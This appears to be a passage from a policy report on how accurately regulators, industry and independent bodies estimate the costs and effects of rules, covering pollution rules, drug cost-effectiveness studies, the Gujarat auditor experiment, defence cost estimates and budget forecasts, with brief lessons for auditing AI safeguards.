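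In 1986, when the RAND Corporation estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial way to make the compound that would replace them in car air conditioners. By the early 1990s, most new American cars used it. RAND's overall estimate was too high. In 1988, after two years of intense research by industry, the EPA estimated the cost under two scenarios. The more pessimistic one was about right, and the other was too low. RAND's estimate might therefore have been fairly accurate for a rule that took effect immediately. When opponents delay a rule by warning about its cost, they can give companies time to bring the cost below what they predicted.

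Estimators sometimes overlook a cheaper method that already exists. OSHA expected metal foundries to spend $11.4 million a year on reducing exposure to formaldehyde, mostly through measures such as better ventilation. The foundries spent about $6 million, largely because they could buy materials that contained less formaldehyde.

Estimates can also be wrong because officials often soften a rule after estimating its cost. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 12 rules in which the agency made changes during drafting that reduced the cost of every rule. They believe agencies often don't update the estimate, especially when the change comes days before publication, though they say the evidence for this is anecdotal.

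Some officials also aim for the highest plausible cost. The EPA division that limited industrial water pollution normally tried to give an upper bound. An agency may fear that a low estimate would embarrass it or weaken the rule in court. A company's engineers may also give high estimates without meaning to mislead. It is easiest for them to quote the price of equipment already on the market, and they have little reason to design something cheaper for a rule that may never take effect. Finally, companies complain when an agency's estimate is much too low, but nobody has as strong a reason to complain when it is much too high, so more overestimates go uncorrected.

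### Industry's figures and the agencies' figures

The most famous overestimate concerns sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. A 1990 US law made power stations hold a permit for each ton they emitted and let them trade the permits. Industry had warned of costs as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits sold for $75 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999. Although the $1,500 was industry's figure, people have cited this gap, a factor of 10 to 20, as proof that the government overestimates costs. The consultancy ICF's forecast, which Harrington and colleagues consider the most relevant to the law, was much lower.

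| Rule | Industry's forecast | Forecast used by regulators | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sulphur dioxide, first phase, per ton | Up to $1,500 | $199–226 | $180 |
| California low-emission cars, per car | $788 | $114 | $83 |

The sulphur dioxide figures in the table are for the marginal cost, which is the cost of removing one more ton. ICF's forecast of this was 11% to 26% too high. The $1,500 figure may not have referred to the first phase, when the limits were looser. Two later studies put the total cost in 1995 at $726 million and $832 million, within ICF's forecast of $450–860 million a year. For the stricter second phase, ICF forecast a marginal cost of $564–740 a ton, while one updated estimate shortly before the phase began was $291. ICF's error was larger there, but far less than a factor of 10. Part of the fall in costs had nothing to do with the law. Cheaper rail transport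 after deregulation let more power stations burn low-sulphur coal, and this and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway.

In California, industry's estimate was more than nine times the later figure. The state's first estimate, $170 in 1990, was about double that figure, and its 1994 estimate was about a third too high. The size of industry's error is uncertain because the later figure came from a survey by the state agency that wrote the rule, and because studies of these cars differed partly in whether they counted indirect costs.

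Other comparisons show a similar but less dramatic pattern. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarises most of them. A 1980 study for the EPA looked at five pollution rules and found that industry had overestimated the necessary investment for four of them and the EPA for three. A 2002 study of rules on fuels and vehicles found that both industry and the EPA usually predicted larger price rises than occurred, but the EPA's predictions were closer. A 1997 study that focused on industry's forecasts for 12 rules found that every forecast was too high, 11 of them by more than a factor of two.

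Agencies can still be badly wrong. In 2011, the EPA forecast that limits on mercury from coal power stations would cost $9.6 billion a year. Legal Planet's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs* reports three later outside estimates. One was about $2 billion, one from an industry group was slightly higher, and one was about an eighth of the EPA's figure. Many power stations had complied without the expensive equipment the EPA expected them to need. Others closed, but natural gas had become so cheap that nobody can say how many would have closed anyway, so the rule's true cost may never be known.

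### Rules that cost more than forecast

In 1988 the EPA estimated that a complete ban on the pesticide aldicarb would cost $135 million. It correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use, but not how badly those substitutes would work. Only about 15% of aldicarb went on potatoes, yet a virus that spread through the potato crop after the ban may have cost more than $100 million by itself. The EPA later allowed aldicarb again in some places.

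The extra high-mounted rear brake light on American cars cost about twice the forecast. Harrington and colleagues left the brake light rule out of the 25 rules they studied because it concerns road safety. British officials expected a rule on major industrial accidents to cost the equivalent of $155 million, and it cost $416 million. For a food hygiene rule that covered butchers' shops, the forecast was $5 million and the actual cost was $25 million.

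There are fewer examples of underestimates than of overestimates, but one very large underestimate can cancel out several modest overestimates. Simpson uses this point to object to the whole record.

### Can an unbiased estimate usually be too high?

An estimator is unbiased if its errors average zero over many estimates. Reviewers have usually tested for bias by counting how many forecasts were too high, or by dividing each forecast by the later figure and averaging the results. Simpson, then at the EPA, argues that an unbiased estimator could fail both tests.

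He starts with a rule that will cost either 50 or 150, with equal odds, so the unbiased estimate is 100. If the rule ends up costing 50, the forecast was 2 times the actual cost, and if it costs 150, the forecast was 0.67 times. These ratios average 1.33, so the estimator appears to exaggerate by a third, even though the errors of +50 and −50 cancel. This happens because dividing by a low actual cost produces a very large ratio. Dividing the actual cost by the forecast instead gives ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1.

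Counting how many estimates were too high or too low doesn't reliably show whether they were biased when costs are lopsided. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing 80 and a 20% chance of costing 180. The unbiased estimate is the average, 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 180 = 100. It will be 20 too high in 80% of cases and 80 too low in the rest.

Real costs are likely to be lopsided because the total is often a unit cost multiplied by the number of units, and occasionally both turn out high together. When Simpson multiplies two quantities that are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, about 60% of the results are below the average.

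That much lopsidedness probably isn't enough to explain the record. Harrington and colleagues' first set of rules included 14 clear misses on total cost, of which 12 were too high. If each miss independently had a 60% chance of being too high, 12 or more would be too high only about 4% of the time. With an 80% chance, as in the second example, this would happen about 45% of the time. So Simpson's objection could explain the whole pattern only if costs are more lopsided than in his illustration, and nobody has enough data to say whether they are.

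He also proposes a better test, which is to fit a line through a graph of later figures against forecasts. If the forecasts are unbiased, the line should pass through the origin and have a slope of 1. He could find only 18 cases with usable totals for both. The line passed close to the origin and had a slope of 0.95 (standard error 0.08), so the data are compatible with no bias.

But the result depends heavily on the Netherlands. Eight of the 18 cases are parts of a single Dutch environmental plan, such as waste management and soil clean-up, and they make up 87% of the forecast costs. Together, the Dutch forecasts were only 13% too high. The six American forecasts add up to $2.3 billion, compared with $1.2 billion for the later figures. These sums are crude because some of the figures are yearly costs and others are totals. The six cases also don't represent American regulation as a whole,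 because five are OSHA rules, including the vinyl chloride and lead rules described above.

The journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), warns that failing to find bias in a few noisy cases is not strong evidence that none exists. Simpson is more worried about the size of the errors. In his 18 cases, the forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times that figure. A regulator deciding on one rule gains little from knowing that such errors might cancel out over many.

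### What later reviews found

The record looks more balanced in a larger 2005 review by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Of 40 federal rules with comparable figures, 16 cost less than forecast, 12 cost more and 12 cost about as much, according to Simpson's summary. Nine of the cases came from Harrington and colleagues, so the review isn't fully independent evidence. A British review from 2006 found five overestimates, two underestimates and one accurate forecast.

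The EPA has also checked some of its own work, in a 2014 study of five rules it had issued between 1995 and 2005. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) combines relevant cases from that study with other published research, for a total of 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. Two of its three authors work at the EPA. The review focuses on why forecasts miss, because few of the studies could establish a rule's total cost.

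For 10 of the 13 rules, companies complied in a different way than the EPA had expected. When the EPA limited pollution from locomotives, for example, it assumed that operators would rebuild most of the existing long-distance fleet within ten years. A later study found that they had rebuilt only 6% of the engines, apparently because they preferred to delay an expensive job and accept higher running costs. When the EPA tightened the rules for paper mills, some mills switched to products that needed less bleaching, so they had to buy less equipment. Elrod and Malik, who discovered this, didn't measure what the switch cost the mills, so the effect on the total cost is unknown.

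The most common source of error was the baseline, which the EPA got wrong in some respect for eight rules. For its 2010 rule on renewable fuels, the agency used a forecast that petrol in 2022 would be almost twice as expensive per gallon as ethanol, so that replacing petrol with ethanol would save a lot of money. But the two prices stayed close together. The agency had used only one forecast of fuel prices, so its analysis couldn't show how much the result depended on that forecast.

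The later measurements have weaknesses too. The locomotive study relied mainly on information from one industry expert, and a study of vehicle inspections used repair costs from a single county in Arizona. Even with perfect accounts, a researcher has to guess what companies would have done without the rule. So when an advance estimate and a later measurement disagree, the later measurement may be the one that is wrong.

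### Which rules get measured

None of these reviews used a random sample of rules. Harrington and colleagues asked more than 50 experts for examples and searched the literature, then kept the rules for which they could find both figures. Several experts were sure that detailed evidence existed for a particular over- or underestimate, but the researchers couldn't find it.

As a result, the sample overrepresents rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable permits or charges for driving into a city centre. They were eight of the 25 rules but are a tiny fraction of all regulation. Economists like such rules and find them easier to study because permits have a public price. The rules also let companies choose the cheapest way to comply, which is probably why the agencies overestimated the unit cost of seven of the eight.

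Without those eight rules, five of the unit-cost estimates in the appendix are too high, six are too low and six are accurate, so the tendency to overestimate disappears. Eight of the total-cost estimates are still too high and only two are too low, but in six of those eight cases the rule also removed less pollution than planned or the agency relaxed it. There is therefore little evidence that ordinary rules achieve what regulators promise for less money than they forecast.

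The same problem affects later work. Eleven of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed are about the sulphur dioxide programme, because power stations have to report unusually detailed data.

Another kind of selection works in the opposite direction, because nobody can measure the cost of a rule that a government abandoned. If officials drop rules that look too expensive, they will drop some whose cost they overestimated and keep some whose cost they underestimated, so the surviving rules should tend to cost more than forecast. The reviews mostly find that rules cost less than forecast, so agencies may have overestimated costs by more, on average, than the surviving rules suggest.

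To get a better sample, Fraas and colleagues recommend planning the later study of a rule when a government adopts it, and deciding then which data researchers will need. This is particularly important for baseline data, which may be impossible to reconstruct after the rule takes effect. A regulator that requires classifiers could ask developers to record their computing costs and refusal rates before then.

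## Does the answer change with who pays for the estimate?

Industry forecast higher costs than regulators did for several pollution rules, but the two sides weren't always estimating the same thing, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much an estimator's interest matters. Medicine offers a better test because drug companies and independent funders have paid for thousands of estimates of the same kind, and sometimes for separate trials of the same drugs. An experiment in India tested the effect more directly by changing who paid the estimators and observing what they reported.

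### What an extra year of health costs

A health service deciding whether to buy a new drug wants to know its cost and its effectiveness, and analysts usually combine them into one number. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra health it brings:

ratio = (C₁ − C₀) / (Q₁ − Q₀)

C₁ and Q₁ are the cost and the patient's health with the new treatment, and C₀ and Q₀ are the same for the baseline, usually an older treatment. Health is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1, a year of illness counts as a fraction, and death counts as 0.

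Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug costs $30,000 more than the old one and gives the average patient an extra 0.5 QALYs. The ratio is $60,000 per QALY, which is too high for a buyer whose limit is $50,000. But if the trial lasted only two years, the analyst has to assume how long the benefit continues afterwards. Assuming a longer benefit might raise the gain to 0.75 QALYs and lower the ratio to $40,000, so the drug would pass without anyone having falsified data.

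The ratio is similar to the first section's cost per percentage point of risk removed. An estimator who wants a measure to look like good value can lower the cost estimate, raise the effectiveness estimate or do a little of both.

### Eight thousand studies

*Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) examined 8,192 cost-effectiveness studies published between 1976 and 2021 and listed in a Tufts University registry. Industry had funded 2,437 of them. More than 78% of the industry-funded studies reported a cost-effectiveness ratio below $50,000, compared with 65.4% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the studies, the odds of reporting a ratio below $50,000 were 2.06 times as high for industry-funded studies as for the others (95% interval 1.82 to 2.33). The odds were 2.95 times as high for a ratio below $100,000 and 3.34 times as high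 for one below $150,000.

The adjusted odds ratio of 2.06 means that the odds of a favourable result (the number of favourable results for each unfavourable one) were about twice as high for industry-funded studies, not that such a result was twice as likely. Before adjustment, the odds were more than 3.5 to 1 for industry-funded studies and about 1.9 to 1 for the others, an odds ratio of a little under 2, but the share of favourable results was only 1.2 times as high. If 65.4% of independent studies are favourable, the adjusted odds ratio implies about 80% for comparable industry-funded ones, a gap of 14 percentage points.

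The gap does not necessarily widen at higher thresholds, even though the odds ratios rise. Suppose 85% of independent studies report a cost-effectiveness ratio below $150,000. An odds ratio of 3.34 would then imply 95% for industry-funded studies, a gap of only 10 points. But the share of unfavourable results would fall by two-thirds, from 15% to 5%, which would be a serious loss for a buyer who relies on published studies for warnings of very poor value.

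An odds ratio also can't show which group of studies is more accurate. Independent estimates can be wrong too, and a public insurer bargaining for a lower price would benefit from a cost-effectiveness ratio that was too high.

Xie and Zhou also compared the ratios themselves, which were 33% lower in industry-funded studies (95% interval 26% to 40%). That difference would turn $60,000 into about $40,000, as in the invented example. But this is an average over different products, so it doesn't mean that industry funding lowers the estimate for any particular product by a third.

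A later paper on cancer treatments, *Sponsorship bias in oncology cost effectiveness analysis* (2023), found much the same pattern in 1,537 studies, 387 of them funded by industry.

| Ratio below | Odds ratio, all diseases | Odds ratio, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.06 | 1.91 |
| $100,000 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| $150,000 | 3.34 | 3.53 |

The cancer studies come from the same registry and years as the larger sample, so most of them were probably already in it, and the agreement isn't an independent replication. It shows that the pattern holds for cancer but adds little evidence that the pattern exists.

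### Do companies study better products?

Companies might pay for studies of the products most likely to do well. This selection could produce the whole gap even if the studies themselves were unbiased. Suppose that 65 of 100 new drugs are good value. Independent researchers study all 100 and correctly report that 65% are good value. Companies study all 65 good drugs but only 18 of the 35 poor ones, and they also report every result correctly. Of the 83 company-funded studies, 65, or 78%, are then favourable. These percentages are very close to Xie and Zhou's.

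Adjustment removes some forms of selection. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* (Langley, 2022), a critical commentary on Xie and Zhou's paper, reports that almost three-quarters of the industry-funded studies were about drugs, compared with just over a third of the others. An unadjusted comparison might therefore confuse the effect of the funder with the difference between drugs and other treatments, such as surgery. But Xie and Zhou found the gap across a wide range of diseases and study designs, and the gap among drug studies alone was one of the largest. Differences in the types of product studied are therefore unlikely to explain it.

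Selection within a type is the harder problem. A registry can record that a study is about a cancer drug, but not how promising the drug looked to the company when it decided to fund the study, so Xie and Zhou couldn't adjust for that.

The gap was smallest among studies based directly on a clinical trial, where the analyst has fewer assumptions to choose than in a model of the patient's whole life. If companies merely picked better products, the gap should be about as large in both kinds of study. This suggests that modelling choices explain part of the gap, though only about a tenth of the studies weren't based on models, and companies may also select products differently when they pay for a trial.

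Narrower comparisons leave less room for selection. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* (2013) covers only statins, a class of drugs that lower cholesterol. Every company-funded study concluded that the company's statin was good value compared with the alternatives, which in some studies were rival statins. Company-funded and independent studies differed especially for people who didn't yet have heart disease. Fewer of these people would have a heart attack without statins, so the result probably depends more on the analyst's assumptions.

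In *A Comparative Assessment of ICER-Sponsored Versus Pharma-Sponsored Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2025), Ngo, who works at a consultancy, matched 15 reports by an independent American institute with studies of the same drugs that drug companies had paid for. The cost-effectiveness ratios in each pair differed by anywhere from less than 1% to 4,268%. The analysts had used different model structures in 12 of the 15 pairs and different clinical data in 14, yet both groups of studies had a median score of 90 on a standard quality checklist. Such a checklist would have given a regulator almost no help in deciding which estimate to trust. These pairs don't show by themselves that funding caused the differences. However, *Investigation of Differences Between Manufacturers and Public Analyses in Health Technology Assessment* compares companies' submissions in Japan with a public body's own analyses,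 and the public results were less favourable.

### The same drug with a different funder

The strongest test of the selection explanation comes from clinical trials, which measure only effectiveness. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) examines trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different funders tested the same drugs against each other. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with its rival Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

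Across all the drugs, Oostrom found that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. The drug's average advantage over the others in the trial rose from 0.35 to 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the results are spread). Its chance of being the most effective drug in the trial rose from 39% to 67%.

Selection of better drugs can't explain this, because Oostrom compared results for the same drug across trials with different funders. She did find that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker drugs to test them against, so a simple comparison of industry-funded and independent trials would exaggerate the effect of funding. But a large effect remains when the drugs are the same. The gap was even larger when she compared only industry-funded trials, probably because rival companies have opposite interests, whereas a university may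 have no interest either way.

Most of the effect arose after the trials, because companies were more likely to publish a trial if their own drug had done well. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, the effect shrank. She found no sign that companies had chosen doses, patients or trial lengths that favoured their drugs, though she could check only the features that the reports recorded. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial in advance if they wanted to publish it. Other norms were changing at the time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

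A regulator can be misled even if every study it reads is honest. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of a classifier that really stops 90% of attacks, and the results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the developer publishes only the best five, their average will be about 92%. An auditor could repeat the calculations in all five reports without finding a mistake.

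Not every comparison finds that funding changes the estimates. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* (2023) examines studies that combine many trials to compare drugs, including drugs that nobody has tested directly against each other. The researchers matched 25 sets of industry-funded results with 25 independent ones. All of the industry-funded sets came with favourable conclusions, compared with 80% of the independent ones, but the estimated effects didn't differ importantly. Industry's estimate was larger in 11 of the 18 comparable pairs. If funding had no effect, a count at least that high would occur about a quarter of the time. The funder seems to have influenced how the results were described more than the estimates themselves.

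A regulator who reads the figures can correct for a flattering summary, like OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-5.5 in the third section. Missing studies and convenient assumptions are harder to correct for, because the regulator has to know what else the estimator could have published or assumed.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Oostrom could compare trials of the same drugs, but she couldn't decide who funded each trial. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which they could decide who paid the auditors. They worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India.

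Since 1996, a court order had required many of Gujarat's most polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Among other safeguards, an auditor couldn't work for the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors therefore probably hadn't taken all the measurements.

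The researchers took all 473 factories in two regions that were eligible for these audits and randomly assigned about half to a reformed system for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Pay | The factory paid a price it had negotiated | A common pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
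| Backchecks | No regular checks | Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of readings again, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on agreement with the backchecks |

The backcheckers measured the same pollutants at the same place, typically ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the experiment, they also visited some of the factories with ordinary audits, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare both kinds of audit with an independent measurement.

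The ordinary audits were very unreliable. For particles in the air, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, but the backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors also put a suspiciously high 73% of factories just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% in the backchecks.

Across all pollutants, 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance. According to the backchecks, about 44% of readings should have been above the limit, so auditors hid roughly two-thirds of the violations. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Around 30% of factories in each group filed no audit, but when the researchers adjusted for this, the reduction was still 19 points.

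### The same auditors in both groups

The more honest auditors might have volunteered for the reformed system, so the experiment could have selected better auditors without improving anyone's behaviour. The researchers could test this because some audit firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, worked under both systems at the same time.

Audit firms that worked under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at factories under the reformed system than at ordinary ones. For all auditors, the difference was 15 points. Each firm had the same owners and experience under both systems, and could spend any extra income from the reformed audits on either kind of work, so the difference must have come mainly from the terms of the audit. Changing a firm's incentives can evidently lead it to report accurately, even if it misreports for other clients.

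This comparison uses only the auditors' reports, so dirtier factories in the reformed group could have produced the same difference. Random assignment makes that unlikely, and the reformed factories were cleaner by the end. The researchers also measured how far each audit firm's readings fell below the backchecks. The same firms understated pollution less at reformed factories, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.12). If the reform had no effect on these firms, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

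The experiment can't show which of the four changes was responsible, because the reformed factories received them all together. With only 473 factories, separate groups for each change would have been too small to give useful results. Duflo and colleagues also think that some of the changes would achieve little alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with backchecks. Assigning auditors at random wouldn't help if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

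There is limited evidence about the separate effects of these changes. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution reported at reformed factories suddenly rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But the researchers introduced it at all the reformed factories at once, so something else that changed for those factories at the start of that year could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that a recent backcheck made auditors more accurate at ordinary factories, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again. The 80% reduction is evidence for the whole package, so a regulator who copied only one of the changes would be relying on more limited evidence like this.

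### What the factories did

The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories. One common measure of water pollution had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre at factories whose waste water received no further treatment, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

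This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and part of the reduction comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11. They argue against capping because the same factories had a record of violations and high readings for other pollutants, so the extreme values were probably genuine.

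The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, probably because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in less than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times. Accurate reports therefore made little difference to a factory that was slightly over the limit.

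The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the damage figures may not apply to Gujarat and that their count of the costs of reducing pollution is incomplete. The experiment lasted only two years, and backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest can arise in AI, because a developer can also choose and pay its own tester. Assigning testers at random and paying them from a common pool would weaken the developer's influence, whatever the testers are measuring.

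The Gujarat arrangement would need some changes, though. An environmental auditor could finish in three one-day visits, while someone who tests an AI safeguard may need months to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for similarly complex work, such as financial auditing. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but probably only a handful of teams can test whether a leading model would help someone make a biological weapon.

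Backchecks would also work well for some of a safety measure's costs. A second team could remeasure how much computing a classifier uses, or judge how many of a random sample of refused requests were harmless. If the team's figures differed greatly from the developer's, the regulator would have good reason to investigate.

Backchecks work much less well for effectiveness. Anthropic's final classifier system, discussed in the third section, had one serious failure in 198,000 queries. A 20% backcheck would cover about 40,000 queries. If the true failure rate matched the reported one, the second team would find no failures 82% of the time. If the true rate were five times as high, they would still find none 37% of the time, so a backcheck of that size could easily miss a large exaggeration. A mismatch wouldn't prove dishonesty either, because the second team might just be better at finding weaknesses.

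Even a perfect repeat of the test would measure only the test score. The share of risk removed also depends on the number and patience of the attackers, which nobody can measure. An estimate of that share is therefore more like a lifetime model of a drug's benefits than a measurement of a factory chimney's emissions. Langley argues that health officials should reject such models altogether because there is no reference point for judging their assumptions about an unknown future. That seems too strong for a regulator who has to decide about a safeguard anyway and would otherwise have to guess. But he is right that an analyst can defend many sets of assumptions, and the funder may prefer some of them.

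Paying for accuracy has the same weakness. The Gujarat formula rewarded auditors for agreeing with the backchecks, which worked because the backchecks were close to the truth. If a regulator paid AI testers the same way, two teams that both used last year's attacks would agree with each other and collect the bonus, even if this year's attackers had found a way past the safeguard.

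## Are independent bodies more accurate?

In Gujarat, auditors reported much more honestly once the factories stopped choosing and paying them. A regulator could go further and take its figures from a body that has no stake in the result. That should reduce bias, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an independent body may know much less than the developer.

Suppose a safety measure will cost $100 million a year. A developer whose estimates are always 10% too high puts the cost at $110 million. A university group has no stake in the result but little data, so half of its estimates are 40% too low and half are 40% too high. The group is unbiased, because $60 million and $140 million average $100 million, but its error is always four times the developer's. If the measure prevents $120 million of expected loss a year, a regulator who uses the developer's figure will rightly adopt it, while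 one who uses the group's figure will wrongly reject it half the time.

Statisticians combine the two kinds of error in one formula:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance measures how widely an estimator's results scatter around their average. With costs in millions of dollars, the developer's mean squared error is 10² + 0 = 100 and the group's is 0 + 40² = 1,600. Averaging estimates reduces variance but not bias. The average of 16 groups like this one would typically be off by about $10 million if their errors were independent, while the average of 16 such developers would still be $110 million.

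A regulator could correct a developer's estimates if it knew they were always 10% too high. But the bias can change direction depending on what the developer is asking for, and nobody learns its size unless someone later compares the estimates with the real costs. Few independent bodies have had their estimates checked this way either, but one in the US Defense Department has.

### Weapons that cost more than planned

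The Defense Department has made independent cost estimates for major weapons since 1972, and the law has required them since 1983. The army, navy or air force also makes its own estimate for any weapon it wants, and it gains from a low one because a programme that looks cheap is easier to get approved. The independent estimate is meant to reveal when that figure is too low, before the department commits to the weapon.

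As far as McNicol, Tyson and colleagues could tell, their 2005 paper, *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems*, was the first published direct check of these estimates, which had been made for more than 30 years. They started with 63 programmes that the department had approved for full development between 1985 and 1998, but found enough records for only 25. They adjusted the later costs for inflation, for changes in the number of weapons and, as far as possible, for features added after approval. They counted an estimate as acceptable if it came within 25% of the adjusted cost.

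| Rating | Armed services' estimates | Independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 8 | 4 |
| Acceptable | 15 | 18 |
| Too high | 2 | 3 |

The independent estimates look less biased, since their errors were almost evenly divided between too low and too high. Their advantage in accuracy, 18 acceptable estimates against 15, is much less certain.

For 17 of the 25 programmes, the two estimates were within 10% of each other, and the researchers gave both the same rating. The whole difference in ratings therefore comes from the other eight, where the independent estimate was more than 10% higher. In five of those eight, only one estimate was acceptable, and four times it was the independent one. If the two sides were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the independent estimates would still happen about one time in five.

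Even those four wins depended on judgement. The researchers couldn't apply the 25% rule strictly to these programmes, partly because the department had cancelled one and restructured another. They rated the independent estimates acceptable because they had correctly identified a major reason the service's figures were too low. The researchers could score the other four cases from the numbers, and in those the service and the independent office were each closer twice. McNicol and colleagues call their results "indicative, not definitive".

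Agreement between the two estimates wasn't very reassuring either. Of the 17 programmes where they agreed, six (35%) cost over 25% more than planned. That is no better than the record of 138 programmes approved between 1970 and 1997, of which 40 (29%) overran by at least 25%. The researchers blamed four of the six overruns on other causes, such as poor management, and still rated the estimates acceptable. The two estimates also weren't fully separate. Until 1992 the independent office mainly reviewed the service's figure and replaced the parts it objected to, so the remaining parts matched automatically.

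The department funded only one programme in the sample entirely on the independent estimate, which was nearly double the service's. The programme's cost still rose by another 20–25%, after allowing for added features, so the service's estimate would have covered less than half of the final bill. Defence officials sometimes object that a higher estimate is self-fulfilling because a programme with a bigger budget will spend it, but there is no sign that the higher estimate created slack in this case.

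Five of the eight disputed programmes got their funding entirely on the basis of the service's estimate. Under the department's unwritten rules, that estimate stood unless someone raised an objection, usually when the independent figure was more than 10% higher. The office then had to show which items explained the gap, such as spare parts or how quickly workers would learn to build the weapon. If the official in charge agreed, only those items changed. A better estimate is of little use if the official doesn't accept it, but this procedure at least shows the official where two estimators disagree. GAO's *The Four Characteristics of a Reliable Cost Estimate and their Best Practices* similarly treats an estimate as credible only if its authors have reconciled it with an independent one. (The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, audits the US government for Congress.)

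The more recent figures look much better. In 2009 Congress gave the job to a new Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE). According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023), median cost growth was 27% for programmes approved in the ten years before the change and 3% for those approved in the ten years after. The median gap between CAPE's estimates and the services' fell from 6.9% to 2.1%.

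These figures come from an account of CAPE's own effectiveness, written for Congress when it was questioning CAPE's role. The comparison also favours the newer programmes, because some were only three or four years old, and buying a weapon usually takes more than ten years. The smaller gap could mean that the services had become more realistic, that CAPE's estimates had moved towards theirs, or that both used the same improved data. The median also gives little information about the worst cases. In 2023, GAO found that 14 of 35 selected programmes accounted for $50 billion of projected cost increases (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

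Older data show a similar fall in average cost growth, from 30% for 15 programmes approved just before independent costing began to 16% for the 40 approved in the following decade. This doesn't show that the independent estimates were accurate, because the services may have produced better figures knowing that someone would check them. The improvement could also have come from either independence or the different method introduced with it. A 2021 blog post by Lofgren, who writes about defence procurement, describes the two basic ingredients of independent costing as independence from a programme's supporters and the use of historical cost data.

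### Election years and budget forecasts

Finance ministries forecast how much a government will collect, spend and borrow, and ministers may gain if the forecast looks good before an election. As late as October 2008, many European governments misjudged that year's deficit by about 2% of GDP. Some economists have therefore proposed leaving the forecasts to an outside body, such as the European Commission.

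In *Fiscal forecast errors*, Merola and Pérez (2013) tested whether international organisations forecast deficits more accurately than governments do. They collected the forecasts made each spring and autumn for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 by the governments, the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The two organisations' errors followed the electoral cycle, as the governments' did, although neither organisation faces elections. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the governments' forecasts were no worse than the international organisations'.

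The proposed explanation is that outsiders copy. A government knows things that outsiders don't, such as how a planned tax will work, so outsiders try to learn them from its published forecast. Their error then has three parts:

outsider's error = ε + ν + θ

Here ε is the ordinary error that anyone would make, ν is the error from missing inside information, and θ is the political bias the outsider picks up from the government. Staying close to the government's forecast reduces ν but increases θ.

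Suppose public data suggest a deficit of 4% of GDP (all numbers here are invented). The government knows that a new tax will reduce it to 3%, but announces 2.5% because an election is coming. An outside forecaster who ignores the announcement will be wrong by 1 percentage point, and one who copies it will be wrong by half a point, so the copied forecast is biased but more accurate. But if the tax will only reduce the deficit to 3.8% and the government still announces 2.5%, ignoring the announcement gives an error of 0.2 points and copying it gives an error of 1.3. The forecaster can't tell which case applies. ESRI, the Irish research institute where Merola worked, describes this as the problem of separating political bias from genuine private information.

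The international organisations weren't entirely independent, because the governments they assess are also their members and can discuss a forecast with the staff before it is published. Merola and Pérez suggest that a national body might do better because it could get more inside information, but they can't test this with their data.

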